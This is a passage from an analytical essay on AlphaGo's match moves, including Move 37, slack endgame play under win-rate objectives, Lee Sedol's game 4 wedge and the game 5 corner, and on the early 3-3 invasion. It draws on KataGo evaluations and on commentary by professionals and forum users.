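KataGo's evaluation gives little support to the claim that Move 37 was decisive. Black had alternatives of about the same quality, so AlphaGo's chances would have been much the same if it had played one of them. The flat evaluation after Move 37 is weaker evidence. An accurate evaluation already assumes that the player will find the best move, so it shifts only when somebody makes a mistake. It would stay flat even after a brilliant move that saved the game.

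Ken Regan came to a similar view the day after the game. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, he wrote that Move 37 (P10) had not won the game in analytical terms, because an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. He acknowledged that this evidence was limited, because AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game and only AlphaGo was strong enough to check the commentators. KataGo is now strong enough to check them, and its evaluation of the move agrees with Regan's.

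The stone on P10 did turn out to be useful, as Hassabis says, but AlphaGo may not have calculated the fight in which it would help. Dean describes a search that looked a limited number of moves ahead and then evaluated the resulting position. A value network trained on the results of finished games learns that certain stones tend to help later, without calculating how. A stone in the open centre, near several unsettled groups, is likely to be one of them.

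The same distinction settles most of the argument about whether the move needed deep search. AlphaGo Lee probably needed a *large* search, since its policy network ranked P10 so low that a short one might never have tried it. It did not need to read very far. Wu points out that no critical tactics depend on the move and that the likely continuations are fairly simple. The difficulty lies in judging how the resulting positions will turn out over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he thinks that nobody could do this by calculation alone, programs included. The 25 percent prior points the same way, because KataGo's network produces it without looking ahead at all. (Search still played a part, since the network learned its preferences from the results of a huge number of earlier searches.)

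A move can also win a game by upsetting the opponent. Regan thought Move 37 had been a psychological blow to Lee, and compared it to Garry Kasparov's match against the chess computer Deep Blue, in which, by Regan's own analysis, Kasparov played 200 rating points below his usual form. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, by Dean's account, and later made mistakes in overtime.

A program's strange move can lead a professional to play worse, as happened in a more recent match. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the South Korean world number one, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones on the board. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *go lives* that KataGo opened the first game with a very strange approach move, and that Shin took it as a sign the program was trying to exploit him. Shin then played too defensively, overreached to make up for it,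 and lost, according to Morse.

Shin described his state of mind in an interview afterwards. Lee never said that Move 37 had affected his play in this way, and he had good reasons to think for a long time about an unfamiliar position. The move may have hurt his play, but if so, that was luck, because nothing in AlphaGo's training rewarded it for surprising an opponent.

### How far to trust KataGo

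AI Sensei and Wu both relied on KataGo, so its weaknesses matter to their assessments. According to Wu, modern Go programs are far better than humans at what he calls smooth positions, where many moves are playable and each has small advantages and drawbacks. They are weaker in long, sharp fights that only exact calculation can resolve. They still outperform humans there on average, but top professionals sometimes out-calculate them. Wu has never heard of a professional beating a top program through better overall judgement.

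Morse's account of the Shin match is similar. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Morse puts the value of the handicap at roughly 18 points, so Shin lost only about 7 of those points during that game. In Morse's opinion, Shin read tactics better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo had better judgement. Shin could read out two continuations and see that he was winning by seven or eight points in both, but he had no reliable way to tell which was better. The result probably overstates Shin's strength a little, because the organisers had turned down some of the features that help KataGo in handicap games.

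*Updates and a New Run*, a post about the KataGo project on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes as two known weaknesses of such programs. Researchers have also trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and the website *Adversarial policies in Go* presents games in which KataGo loses to it by missing a danger that a human beginner might have seen. In one of them, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91 percent, 25 moves before it lost a large group and, with it, the game.

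So a confident evaluation from KataGo can be completely wrong, but its evaluation of Move 37 is much less likely to be. At that point in game 2, the fight in the lower left had paused and no large group was in immediate danger. KataGo did not exist yet, so neither player was steering towards a position it would misjudge. The choice between P10, P7 and an extension elsewhere was a matter of judgement, and Wu and Morse both rate KataGo's judgement far above any human's. Its evaluation of the fighting around moves 151 to 159 deserves more caution.

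KataGo's favorable rating of the move is not fully independent evidence, because KataGo and AlphaGo Lee both learned to evaluate positions from self-play. The rating also assumes that both sides continue at about KataGo's level, so it cannot show whether P10 was the best practical choice against Lee Sedol in a timed game.

### "Move 37" as shorthand

People now use "Move 37" to mean a machine's idea that works well and that no human would have had. Hassabis, for example, writes that AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's coding agent, had its "own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Others use the phrase more specifically, to claim that reinforcement learning can produce ideas that a system could never get from imitating humans.

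The original move fits this second use quite well. AlphaGo Lee contained a network that only imitated humans, and that network alone would almost never have played P10. AlphaGo chose the move because it also had evaluations learned from self-play and a search that could use them. KataGo, which learned by self-play, later found the same idea much more easily.

Move 37 is a weaker example of an idea beyond human reach. Strong players had ignored the move, but the 1 in 10,000 figure only means that it was a rare choice, and Takemiya had sacrificed territory for the centre more boldly in his own games. Wu considers Move 37 the same kind of move as the surprising ones human experts play. He says that a top professional can find moves by intuition that most strong amateurs would not consider, and that the programs do this to a greater degree.

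Move 37 was also not clearly better than the alternatives, though being clearly better is usually part of what people mean by the phrase. This makes the comparison with AlphaEvolve awkward. Anyone can check whether a new method for multiplying matrices improves on the old one by counting the operations, but the case for Move 37 rests on estimates, which show that it was one of several good moves.

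Whether the move was creative depends mostly on how one defines the word. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and said that this move had changed his mind, although the program found it by calculating probabilities. In the documentary, one of DeepMind's engineers calls AlphaGo a very simple program, and Dean, who teaches its components to students, basically agrees. Bailey is happy to call the move creative if creativity can mean sampling from probability distributions. She would have found it stranger if millions of games of self-play had produced only moves that humans already knew.

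Hassabis calls Move 37 a glimpse of what AI might do, but he would consider an AI truly inventive only if it could come up with a game as deep as Go.

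## Moves that looked wrong and were: slack endgames and the losses of control in games 4 and 5

Commentators doubted Move 37, but later programs rated it well. The commentators were right to doubt several of AlphaGo's other moves in the match. Some of these gave away points that AlphaGo could spare, while others spoiled a good position. AlphaGo did not recover from the latter in game 4.

### Move 167 and the narrow win

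In game 2, AlphaGo played L11 at move 167, soon after the three moves in the centre that An Younggil had called brilliant. It looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance, but Lee resigned 44 moves later. An then suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be "a declaration of victory".

One of AlphaGo's developers had explained the idea with an example. Suppose the program can win by 20 points with a probability of 80 percent, or by 1½ points with a probability of 99 percent. AlphaGo's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the two plans are worth

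0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−1) = 0.60

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

and it chooses the narrow win. The margins don't appear in either line. A program that maximised its average margin would choose the other plan. If it lost by 10 points whenever it lost, the risky plan would average 14 points and the safe one about 1.4.

Taking the 99 percent is correct play. But the same objective also lets a program give points away without getting any safety in return. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe the win rate as an S-shaped curve:

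win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

The lead is the expected margin in points after komi, and β is higher when the final score is more certain. With β = 1, a player two points ahead wins 88 percent of the time, and wasting those two points lowers that to 50 percent. A player ten points ahead wins 99.995 percent of the time, and still wins 99.966 percent of the time after wasting two points. A neural network's estimates are not accurate enough to detect a difference that small, so the choice between a careful move and a wasteful one becomes almost arbitrary. Morandin and colleagues attribute AlphaGo's poor endgame moves to this, and find examples in many of its games that did not end in resignation.

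Game 5 shows that AlphaGo could estimate a high win rate with a small lead. Fan reports in *Game 5*, his commentary for DeepMind, that AlphaGo put its chance of winning at 86 percent after move 106 and 92 percent at move 144. Yet AlphaGo, playing White, was only a few points ahead after the last major exchange, at move 180. Fan took its solid jump at move 100 as a sign that it rated its chances very highly.

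An's explanation therefore fits move 167, but the result of game 2 doesn't prove it, because Lee was short of time and might have failed to punish even a real mistake.

### What KataGo does with a lead

KataGo offers a way to test the explanation, because its search also values points. Wu added this aim to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. KataGo values a game that ends with a margin of x points at

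sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / 19)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is a bonus or penalty for the score and always stays between −c and +c. In KataGo's main training run, Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days and to 0.4 after that. The 19 is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins. An extra point is worth most near that prediction and less and less further away, so KataGo gains little by playing for an unlikely, very large win.

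Applying the formula to the developer's example requires assuming that KataGo predicts a 10-point win and that it loses by 10 points whenever it loses. With c = 0.4, the two plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Value of winning and losing | Average score term | KataGo's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent chance of winning by 1½ | 0.98 | −0.11 | 0.87 |
| 80 percent chance of winning by 20 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.66 |

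KataGo also takes the narrow win. Changing the assumptions does not change that choice, because the score term can make up at most about half of the 0.38 difference in the first column. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report on Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo, therefore goes too far when it contrasts AlphaGo with a perfectionist that plays for the largest margin.

KataGo does give weight to points, though. On the same assumptions, it would switch to the 20-point plan once that plan's chance of winning reached 89 percent, while AlphaGo would switch only at 99 percent. Giving up ten percentage points of winning chance for a bigger margin is a mistake when only the result counts, so the score term can cause errors of its own.

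KataGo's preference for larger wins matters most when two moves are equally safe. Near the predicted score, KataGo treats one extra point as worth about two thirds of a percentage point of win rate. If one move wins by 1½ points and another by 5½, both with 99 percent probability, KataGo's objective clearly favours the larger win, while AlphaGo's gives no reason to prefer either. KataGo also plays its training games to the end, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, resigned lost ones, so KataGo trains on more positions where the winner is no longer in doubt.

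KataGo's documentation describes the effect as "reducing slack play in the endgame when winning". Morandin and colleagues got a similar result on the 9×9 board. They modified Leela Zero so that its network estimated the lead as well as the certainty of the result, and its search could aim for a higher score. Human players who reviewed the games found that the new program made fewer wasteful moves than Leela Zero.

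KataGo's endgame is still imperfect. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on endgame puzzles that a solver can work out exactly. In 345 positions derived from one puzzle, KataGo with a short search always chose a move that preserved the best result, but it chose the locally most valuable move only 74 percent of the time. A slightly smaller move need not lower the final score, so the other 26 percent did not necessarily lose points. But in matches that began from another set of won positions, KataGo failed to win about 9 percent of games. In one puzzle it never found the only winning move, even after more than 200,000 search steps. These positions are unusually delicate, often with half a point at stake.

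AlphaGo's objective led it to give away some points for no benefit, and most of that waste disappears when a program's objective also includes the score. It gave up other points for safety, which was sound play, and KataGo does the same. L11 could be an example of either, and An's remark does not make clear which.

### Lee's wedge in game 4

AlphaGo had Black again in game 4, on 13 March, and the first 11 moves repeated those of game 2. Lee took territory along the edges and in the corners, and let Black build up the top and the centre. He then staked the game on reducing that area. An all-or-nothing fight made sense against a program so good at collecting small advantages. By move 76, however, commentators had begun to think Lee's position hopeless.

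Lee then played L11, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones). In the diagram, *a* marks AlphaGo's reply at K10 and *b* marks L10, the reply most of the later discussion is about.

```
      G   H   J   K   L   M   N   O   P
14    B   .   .   .   .   B   W   W   .
13    B   .   .   W   .   .   B   W   .
12    W   .   .   .   .   B   B   W   .
11    .   .   .   B   78  B   W   B   W
10    .   B   .   a   b   .   W   B   B
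 9    .   .   W   .   B   .   W   .   .
```

After K10, White's centre stones eventually broke out. Gu Li called the wedge a divine move and said he had not seen it coming. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that commentators judged move 78 brilliant and move 79 a mistake.

Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but only realised this at move 87. He explained that he was referring to the value network's output, which was around 70 percent at move 79 and "dived on move 87" (tweets quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016).

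Professionals judged some of AlphaGo's moves after the wedge more harshly than others. They thought moves 83 and 85 were appropriate. David Ormerod, who wrote about the match for Go Game Guru, saw moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of programs that use this kind of search. Lee was ahead by move 92. Move 105, at L7, was the final losing move in An's view. On this reading, AlphaGo lost its advantage with K10, but the game was still playable until the program made a string of worse moves.

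The flat losing end of the win-rate curve, where a program has trouble telling good moves from bad ones, probably does not explain that string. AlphaGo resigned when its estimate fell below 20 percent, which did not happen until move 180, so during the string the estimate was presumably still in a range where moves should have made a visible difference. Another possible cause is the averaging in the search. A threat that fails against the obvious answer can look attractive for a while if the average includes many continuations in which the opponent answers badly.

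### Does move 78 work?

On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) asked in the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* what happens if Black answers at L10. That move leaves the wedge stone with only one empty point next to it, so Black threatens to capture it.

Myungwan Kim had looked at L10 on the American Go Association's broadcast and found nothing for White. In a video after the game, Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5-dan professional, also looked for a White answer and found none. An's main line was Black L10, White J11, Black J10, White G11, Black F10, White K12, Black G10. The last move protects Black against a cut at H14. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9-dan, also concluded that the wedge did not work, even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

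The best case for White in the thread is a line in which Lee only threatens to break out. He uses the threat to reduce the top by about 10 points, keeps the initiative and gains perhaps 15 points on the right. The poster who relayed the line called the result somewhat difficult for White but close enough to play on.

KataGo's analysis later supported the sceptics. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of game 4, KataGo still rates Black comfortably ahead after the wedge. Programs like KataGo are least reliable in sharp fights like this one, but the professionals had reached the same conclusion four years earlier by reading out the moves.

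This does not mean Lee made a mistake. A player who is already losing has no winning move and can only choose the one that is hardest to answer. Later in the thread Solomon, a strong amateur, withdrew the suggestion that the wedge was a bluff, arguing that it was White's best move in any case. Lee said much the same at the press conference. He had expected the position to offer something easier, could find no other move, and was puzzled by the praise.

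### Why AlphaGo missed the right answer

AlphaGo's policy network gave the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo had hardly examined the move in advance and had little stored analysis to draw on when Lee played it. This low probability is the usual explanation for the collapse, but it does not explain AlphaGo's reply, because once the stone was on the board, the search started from the new position and the move's probability no longer mattered. AlphaGo took its usual time of about a minute and still chose K10.

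AlphaGo more likely misjudged what came next. The value network's 70 percent estimate was not absurd at move 79, because Black was still winning with L10. But AlphaGo wrongly treated K10 as good enough, and the estimate stayed high for several moves after Black played it. A forum user called yoyoma inferred from this that a longer search at move 79 would probably not have helped, because the problem lay too many moves ahead.

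beSUCCESS quotes a more general explanation from David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo. He said that learning from self-play can leave holes in a program's knowledge, and that these are hard to predict and hard to find through internal testing alone. If AlphaGo trained against another AlphaGo with the same blind spot, neither would have exploited it.

### The corner in game 5

Lee asked to play Black in game 5, so AlphaGo played White. A fight in the lower right began to go badly for Lee. After move 57, many live commentators had found a strong continuation for White, and Fan thought the game would end immediately if White's stones escaped. AlphaGo instead played T7, Lee answered at Q4, and the white stones were dead.

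Redmond suggested that AlphaGo had overlooked the "tombstone squeeze", a technique for capturing stones in a corner. Human players learn it as a shape and recognise it at a glance, but a program that does not know the shape has to work through a long sequence of moves. Ormerod and An criticised all of White's moves from 48 to 58, which used up threats and other possibilities that White might have needed later, and thought they gave Lee the lead. Hassabis said AlphaGo had made a bad mistake, and Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* describes it as clawing its way back.

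Fan's account is milder. He had AlphaGo's data and reports that its win rate barely changed when the stones died, so he concluded that the program was not confused as it had been in game 4. He still calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but he points out that the dead stones later helped White in the upper right. White played O17 there at move 60. The move would have failed earlier, but now Black could not refute it without letting White rescue the stones in the lower right. By move 68 White had gained a lot in the upper right, and AlphaGo's estimated win rate was above 70 percent, up from 56 percent after move 26.

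The exchange could have hurt AlphaGo's position even though its estimated win rate held steady. If AlphaGo had not seen the stronger continuation, its estimate before move 58 was too low and would not have fallen when it gave that continuation up. In game 4 its estimate had also stayed high after a serious mistake. Fan himself says that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game, which would make the exchange an error even if White was still ahead afterwards. It is less clear how much the exchange hurt White's position. Ormerod thought White had only drawn level by move 90, when AlphaGo put its chances at 84 percent.

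Lee may have been misled by the mistake too. At move 79 he made his group at the top safer instead of running out into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have run out nine times out of ten, and attributes the safer move to Lee feeling ahead after his unexpected gains in the corner. In AlphaGo's analysis, running into the centre was the better move, and the outcome after it was uncertain.

### Telling the moves apart

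During play, commentators had little evidence for judging L11 in game 2, K10 in game 4 and T7 in game 5, since AlphaGo gave no visible sign that any of them might be a mistake. In game 2 commentators had repeatedly suspected errors and then seen the program win, so by game 4 they had good reason to wait before calling a move bad. An explained slack moves as a declaration of victory, but applying that explanation to K10 would have excused a blunder.

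Strong players also missed moves that looked simple afterwards. An said he had not seen L10 while watching. Gu Li and Ke Jie both discussed the wedge on their broadcasts, but the parts Solomon checked did not cover L10, so their admiration was not a judgment of whether the wedge worked.

Professionals later checked these moves in different ways, depending on the type of position. In game 4, they could set up the board, try L10 and follow the variations to the end. This took time but didn't require a stronger program, and Kim had done most of it before the day was over. For an endgame move, they count points instead. If a professional can show that a move loses two points and that the player was ahead by more than that, the move was wasteful but safe. Neither method works well for a question of judgement such as Move 37.

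During the games, DeepMind could see AlphaGo's own estimate of its win rate, but the commentators could not. The estimate showed AlphaGo ahead when it played safely, which supports An's reading of slack moves in general. But it cannot reveal a mistake that AlphaGo's evaluation missed. A better test of T7 would be to have KataGo compare it with the continuation that the live commentators had found for White.

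## The early 3-3 invasion and the new Magic Sword variation

After the match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's next surprises came in the corners. On 10 April 2017, a few weeks before AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie, DeepMind presented two of them in a blog post, *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017). They were an invasion at the 3-3 point near the start of the game and a new variation of the Magic Sword, a notoriously complicated joseki. Baker and Fan wrote that both defied conventional theory but proved sound on deeper inspection. Later evidence supports their view of the invasion, but there is much less evidence about the Magic Sword variation.

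### The textbook sequence

Suppose White has a stone on the 4-4 point D4, with nothing else nearby, and Black invades at C3. White can block on either side. If White chooses D3, Black pushes up to C4, and one version of the textbook sequence continues White C5, Black B5, White C6, Black B6, White C7.

Black then plays a hane on the bottom edge at D2, a diagonal move around the end of White's stones. White stops it at E2, Black connects at C2, and White protects at F3. Numbers in the diagram mark these last four moves, counting the invasion as move 1.

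```
      A   B   C   D   E   F   G
 8    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
 7    .   .   W   .   .   .   .
 6    .   B   W   .   .   .   .
 5    .   B   W   .   .   .   .
 4    .   .   B   W   .   .   .
 3    .   .   B   W   .   12  .
 2    .   .   11  9   10  .   .
 1    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

Black has about ten points in the corner and can play elsewhere next, but White's stones shut Black in on both sides. White's last move makes that wall much stronger because, together with D3 and E2, it surrounds E3 on three sides, a shape called a tiger's mouth. If Black plays at E3, White can capture the stone immediately, so Black cannot cut there.

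The wall has another weak point at D5, where Black could separate D4 from C5. *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), an article on the amateur strategy blog *resigning in sente*, says the tiger's mouth helps there too. White's lower stones have such good shape that White can sometimes ignore a threat to cut at D5 and settle the two halves of the wall separately.

Professionals considered this a bad trade for Black early in the game because the wall faces two sides where Black has no stones to limit its effect. In *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, an analysis for the European Go Federation, Lin (2017) wrote that players would once have ridiculed an invasion under a lone 4-4 stone. *Go’s ‘SamSam’*, a January 2024 column in Asia Business Daily, describes a taboo that teachers passed on to their pupils. Beginners invaded the corner early, and stronger players saw this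 as petty grabbing of territory. In the forum thread *Many Faces of Go program considers the 3-3 invasion bad*, a player reports that the joseki library of this older Go program also marks the invasion as a bad move.

Players accepted an exception when White had already extended from D4 along both sides. Black could then invade, because White's new wall would stand too close to one of the extensions and make it inefficient. But Takagawa Kaku, a leading Japanese player of the 1950s, warned against invading when one of the extensions was wide. White would block on that side, and the wall would make the wide extension as valuable as possible.

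One professional came close to AlphaGo's idea decades earlier. In the first game of the 1980 Tengen title match, Yamabe Toshiro invaded Kato Masao's upper right corner at move 12. In *Early-early 3-3*, the Go historian John Fairbairn (2024) reports that KataGo seems to rate this as the best move. After the game, Yamabe asked whether the invasion had been too early, and Kato thought perhaps it had. Yamabe admitted he had played it mainly because he did not know what to do in the lower right.

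Other players in Fairbairn's discussion pointed out that Kato already had stones on both sides of the corner, so the older rule would have allowed the invasion. AlphaGo's new idea was to invade before the opponent had played on the sides. Yamabe also played the hane and connection on the second line, and KataGo rated those moves well in his position. Because Kato already had those side stones, the stronger wall probably gained him less than it would have on an empty board.

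### What AlphaGo left out

AlphaGo stopped before move 9. It left out D2, E2, C2 and F3 and played elsewhere on the board.

Those four moves improve White's wall. They had seemed harmless to Black because White has to answer D2 at E2 and then protect the cut, so Black keeps the initiative. If Black omits them, Black still has the initiative, because White made the last move at C7, but the wall has no tiger's mouth and the lower side stays open. Lin calls this a blind spot in Go theory, since everyone who had learned the joseki played the exchanges automatically.

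Black's corner is a little less secure without the exchanges, but Black doesn't have to repair it at once. Baker and Fan point out that Black can either escape along the left side or finish the joseki later. If White prevents one, Black can do the other. According to resigning in sente's analysis, White can attack the corner first in several ways, but Black lives after all of them with correct play. An extra move in the corner is therefore slow for either player. Black can instead play on the lower side, which is valuable in itself and reduces the value of White's wall.

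AlphaGo made a forcing exchange unusually early with the peep in game 2 against Lee, but here it held back an exchange that players usually made straight away. Its habits therefore don't follow a simple rule about forcing moves. In both cases, the right choice depends on whether the opponent's forced reply is worth more than the stone that forces it.

The resulting corner shape wasn't entirely new either. Players had long accepted a jump into the 3-3 point after Black approached a 4-4 stone and White answered with a pincer, a stone on the far side of the approaching one. Players discussing *AlphaGo joseki (Zero and Master)*, a catalogue of the programs' corner sequences, on the Online-Go forum noticed that AlphaGo Master's preferred sequence after a pincer matched the direct invasion except for the approach stone and the pincer. One of them concluded that this exchange hardly mattered, which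 would mean AlphaGo had found that Black could invade without it.

### From AlphaGo Master to the self-play games

The early invasion predates AlphaGo Zero, although people often associate the two. AlphaGo Master played it in online games around New Year 2017. According to Lin, it invaded at move 19 of game 23, against Kim Jiseok, and at move 29 of game 36, against Gu Zihao. Michael Redmond also counted two early invasions in 60 games, in the AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017). He said even those two were shocking, because it was common knowledge among professionals that invading so early was bad.

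After the match with Ke Jie in May 2017, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Redmond counted about 40 early 3-3 invasions in these games, one of which has three. He said that this version would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind did not publish until October, produced its own 3-3 sequences during training.

AlphaGo played both sides in the later self-play games, so a fair comparison counts each player separately. Master invaded 2 times in 60 appearances, or about once in 30. In self-play, AlphaGo invaded about 40 times in 100 appearances, roughly twelve times the rate. The newer version may have valued the move more, but its opponent had also changed, and a player can invade only if the opponent leaves a 4-4 stone open to it. The counts can't separate these causes. They also don't measure how good the move is, because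 Master won every online game and AlphaGo was both winner and loser in every self-play game.

AlphaGo answered the invasion differently from human players. In *Imitating AlphaGo*, a forum analysis of the seventh self-play game, White meets the push at C4 with a knight's move to C6 instead of the hane at C5. Black then pushes at C5. Human players had occasionally made this push, but had much more often played B6. (The sequence occurs in the upper left of the game, and the coordinates given here are the matching points in the lower left.)

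AlphaGo also chose B6 in a few later self-play games, where it had 120 seconds a move instead of 45. This suggests that the choice was close or depended partly on the length of the search, though the forum analysis acknowledges that it doesn't prove B6 is better. The analysis also doesn't settle why White blocked on one side of the corner rather than the other. Professionals who copied such a sequence move by move could not tell which parts were essential.

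### The first professional games

Baker and Fan reported that the invasion caused a great stir among professionals, at least one of whom had already played it in an official game. Zhou Ruiyang, who had worked on the commentaries to the Lee match, told DeepMind that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". Lin's first example is a game between Yu Zhiying and Park Yeonghun on 27 March 2017, less than three months after AlphaGo Master's online series.

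At first, invaders generally planned to let the opponent build a wall, keep the initiative and use it to place a stone that limited the wall's reach. Li Zhe, the Chinese professional who had written about the Lee match, saw the invasion as more aggressive because it takes away the 4-4 stone's base, the space near the edge where a group makes eyes. He considered an ordinary approach too gentle because it lets the 4-4 stone settle. If Li Zhe is right, the wall may need defending, and the invader can attack it.

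He tried this against Li Xuanhao on 27 April, invading at move 7. Ke Jie, who was preparing to play AlphaGo, soon began using the idea and played it in almost every official game for the next few weeks. Lin follows five games by the two men, including one they played against each other. The defenders tried different ways to make their walls useful.

| Invader and defender | How the defender used the wall | What followed |
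|---|---|---|
| Li Zhe against Li Xuanhao | Approached the invader's dividing stone from the far side | The wall was no stronger than the stones dividing it, and the game favoured Li Zhe |
| Ke Jie against Lee Donghoon | Took the initiative with a double hane to play on the right first | Ke Jie divided the side anyway, and Lee later spent a move strengthening the wall |
| Ke Jie against Li Zhe | Took the initiative and closed off the lower side | The corner was too big, and Ke Jie later destroyed the centre and won |
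| Ke Jie against Dang Yifei | Added a move on the lower side to strengthen the wall | Ke Jie invaded elsewhere and moved ahead in territory |
| Ke Jie against Li Qincheng | Attacked the dividing stone from the wall's side | The defender had to surround territory with the wall, and Ke Jie reduced it and won |

In the last of these, on 16 May, Ke Jie invaded at move 6. Lin calls this the earliest 3-3 invasion in an official game up to then. A column in the AGA E-Journal later reported Ke Jie invading with Black's second stone, at move 3. Black cannot invade sooner, since White must first place a stone on a 4-4 point.

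These results are encouraging for the invasion but don't show how good it is, because Ke Jie was the world number one and would have won most such games with ordinary openings too. The defenders were also facing a shape that nobody had practised. Lin thought that both players in the Li Qincheng game misjudged the timing of a second-line exchange, and attributed this to inexperience. Ke Jie's winning streak ended against Tan Xiao, in his last match before facing AlphaGo. He did not invade at the 3-3 point in that game, and Lin could not explain why.

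Some players were already arguing that the usual approach had been a mistake and that the 3-3 invasion should be the first choice against a 4-4 stone. Lin thought it was too early to abandon the 4-4 point, but expected authors to have to rewrite their joseki books once the invasion's value was clear. Players had even begun to answer the invasion by playing elsewhere.

### How defenders improved

White's weakest move turned out to be C6, the extension after Black's hane at B5. Once Black stopped playing the second-line exchanges that strengthened White's wall, White was giving up the corner and the initiative for influence that wasn't especially strong. By February 2021, the extension had largely disappeared from high-level openings, according to "resigning in sente".

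White now usually chooses between keeping the corner and keeping the initiative. Each sequence in the table starts after Black C3, White D3 and Black C4, with White to play.

| Sequence | Moves | Invader (Black) gets | Defender (White) gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | C5, B5, C6, B6, C7, then D2, E2, C2, F3 | Corner and initiative | Strong wall |
| AlphaGo Master's shortened version | C5, B5, C6, B6, C7 | Unfinished corner and initiative | Wall with weaknesses |
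| Double hane | C5, B5, B6 and a short exchange of captures | Strong shape outside and initiative | Corner |
| Invader's knight's move | D5, B6 | Corner | Wall and initiative |
| Push | D5, C5, C6, B6 | Corner | Wall and initiative |

In the double hane, White bends around Black's stones at C5 and again at B6. Black captures a stone on the outside, which leaves a *ponnuki*, a strong diamond of four stones with influence in every direction. The invader has traded the corner for influence, the reverse of the textbook result.

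In the last two sequences, White extends at D5 instead. Black gets the corner, but White gets the outside and can choose where to play next. This is better for White than AlphaGo Master's version, in which White used an extra move on the wall and Black had the initiative. Black still avoids strengthening White without getting something in return, but the modern invasion favors Black less than the early games suggested.

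The two sequences are almost equal in value. *The 3-3 Invasion 3* (resigning in sente, 2021) puts the usual difference at 0.1 points by KataGo's estimate, and almost never above 0.2. After the push, Black still needs a move at the 3-2 point next to the invading stone. If Black returns to the corner first, Black gets a large move there. If White returns first and a ladder works, White can force a favourable sequence. After the knight's move, neither player gains much by returning first.

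To test this, the blog ran several KataGo games from one typical opening, some with the push and some with the knight's move. After the push, KataGo generally prioritized returning to the corner. After the knight's move, it played elsewhere for a long time, and the first return came at move 30. The choice therefore changes the plan for the next few moves but has little effect on who is winning.

White can also answer the push at C4 with a knight's move to C6, as AlphaGo did in its self-play games. Professionals sometimes play this, but it leads to many difficult variations. According to the blog, the advantages are tiny and amateurs can avoid the whole sequence without loss. Invading early has become standard, but AlphaGo's favourite reply is now one of several options for professionals.

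### Which side to block

Because D4 is equally far from both edges, White can block at D3 or C4, and the sequences that follow are mirror images. White's choice decides which side of the board the outside stones will face.

For the double hane, resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 2-1* (2021) advises White to make Black's ponnuki face a neighbouring corner that White already holds, because it has less room to develop there. If it faces a black corner, Black's stones can work together. In a simple opening, though, KataGo's win rate for the better direction is only 0.1 percentage points higher.

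The difference grows when there are more stones on the board. In one example, the defender has a slightly vulnerable group on one side, and the invader already has strong stones on the other. Under the ordinary rule, the ponnuki should go near the vulnerable group. KataGo rates it higher next to the invader's strong stones, even though it partly duplicates their effect there. That choice gains 0.5 points, or about 6 percentage points of win rate.

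At that rate, the 0.1 points that usually separate the knight's move from the push would equal a little over one percentage point, but only roughly, because the rate changes with the position. Choosing the direction carelessly can therefore lose the defender several times as much as choosing the weaker of the two standard sequences.

### Against an ordinary approach

Players in 2017 asked whether the invasion was merely playable or better than an approach. Robert Jasiek, the amateur who had compared Move 37 with Takemiya's style, wrote in Fairbairn's 2024 discussion that KataGo ranks the 3-3 point as the best move against a lone 4-4 stone. He was talking about White's first move, so by his account the invasion is never too early. He didn't say by how much it is better, so an approach may be practically as good.

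Published KataGo analysis doesn't establish how much better or worse the early 3-3 invasion is than an approach. KataGo's opening books, which record long analyses of the best early moves, cover small boards such as 9×9, where a corner invasion affects the whole board. The figures in *resigning in sente*'s articles only compare ways of continuing after the invasion.

In the same 2024 discussion, a strong amateur called kvasir posted game database results for corners where the defender already had stones on both sides, as is common in the Chinese opening. Players who invaded won 57 percent of 142 games, while those who approached won 50 percent of 72. Chance alone could produce that gap in samples this small, and the games mix different whole-board positions. The results also concern corners that older theory already allowed players to invade. Kvasir suspected that many professionals approached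 because they wanted a complicated fight in which they could outplay their opponents.

The invasion can still be wrong in a particular position. Redmond describes AlphaGo as invading provided there is no urgent fighting elsewhere. Timing also depends on which side will benefit from the defender's wall. If White has many stones facing the same way, a wall may complete a large framework, and Black may do better to approach from that direction to prevent it. KataGo seems to give this less weight than Takagawa did. Fairbairn accepts that the programs' evaluations differ from Takagawa's, but doubts that any amateurs, or even most professionals, really understand why.

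The best-supported verdict is that KataGo ranks the invasion at or near the top of its list in many openings, often alongside an approach. This differs sharply from the old view that the invasion was a mistake, but it doesn't support the 2017 claim that the approach had been the mistake all along.

### Whether professionals still play it as often

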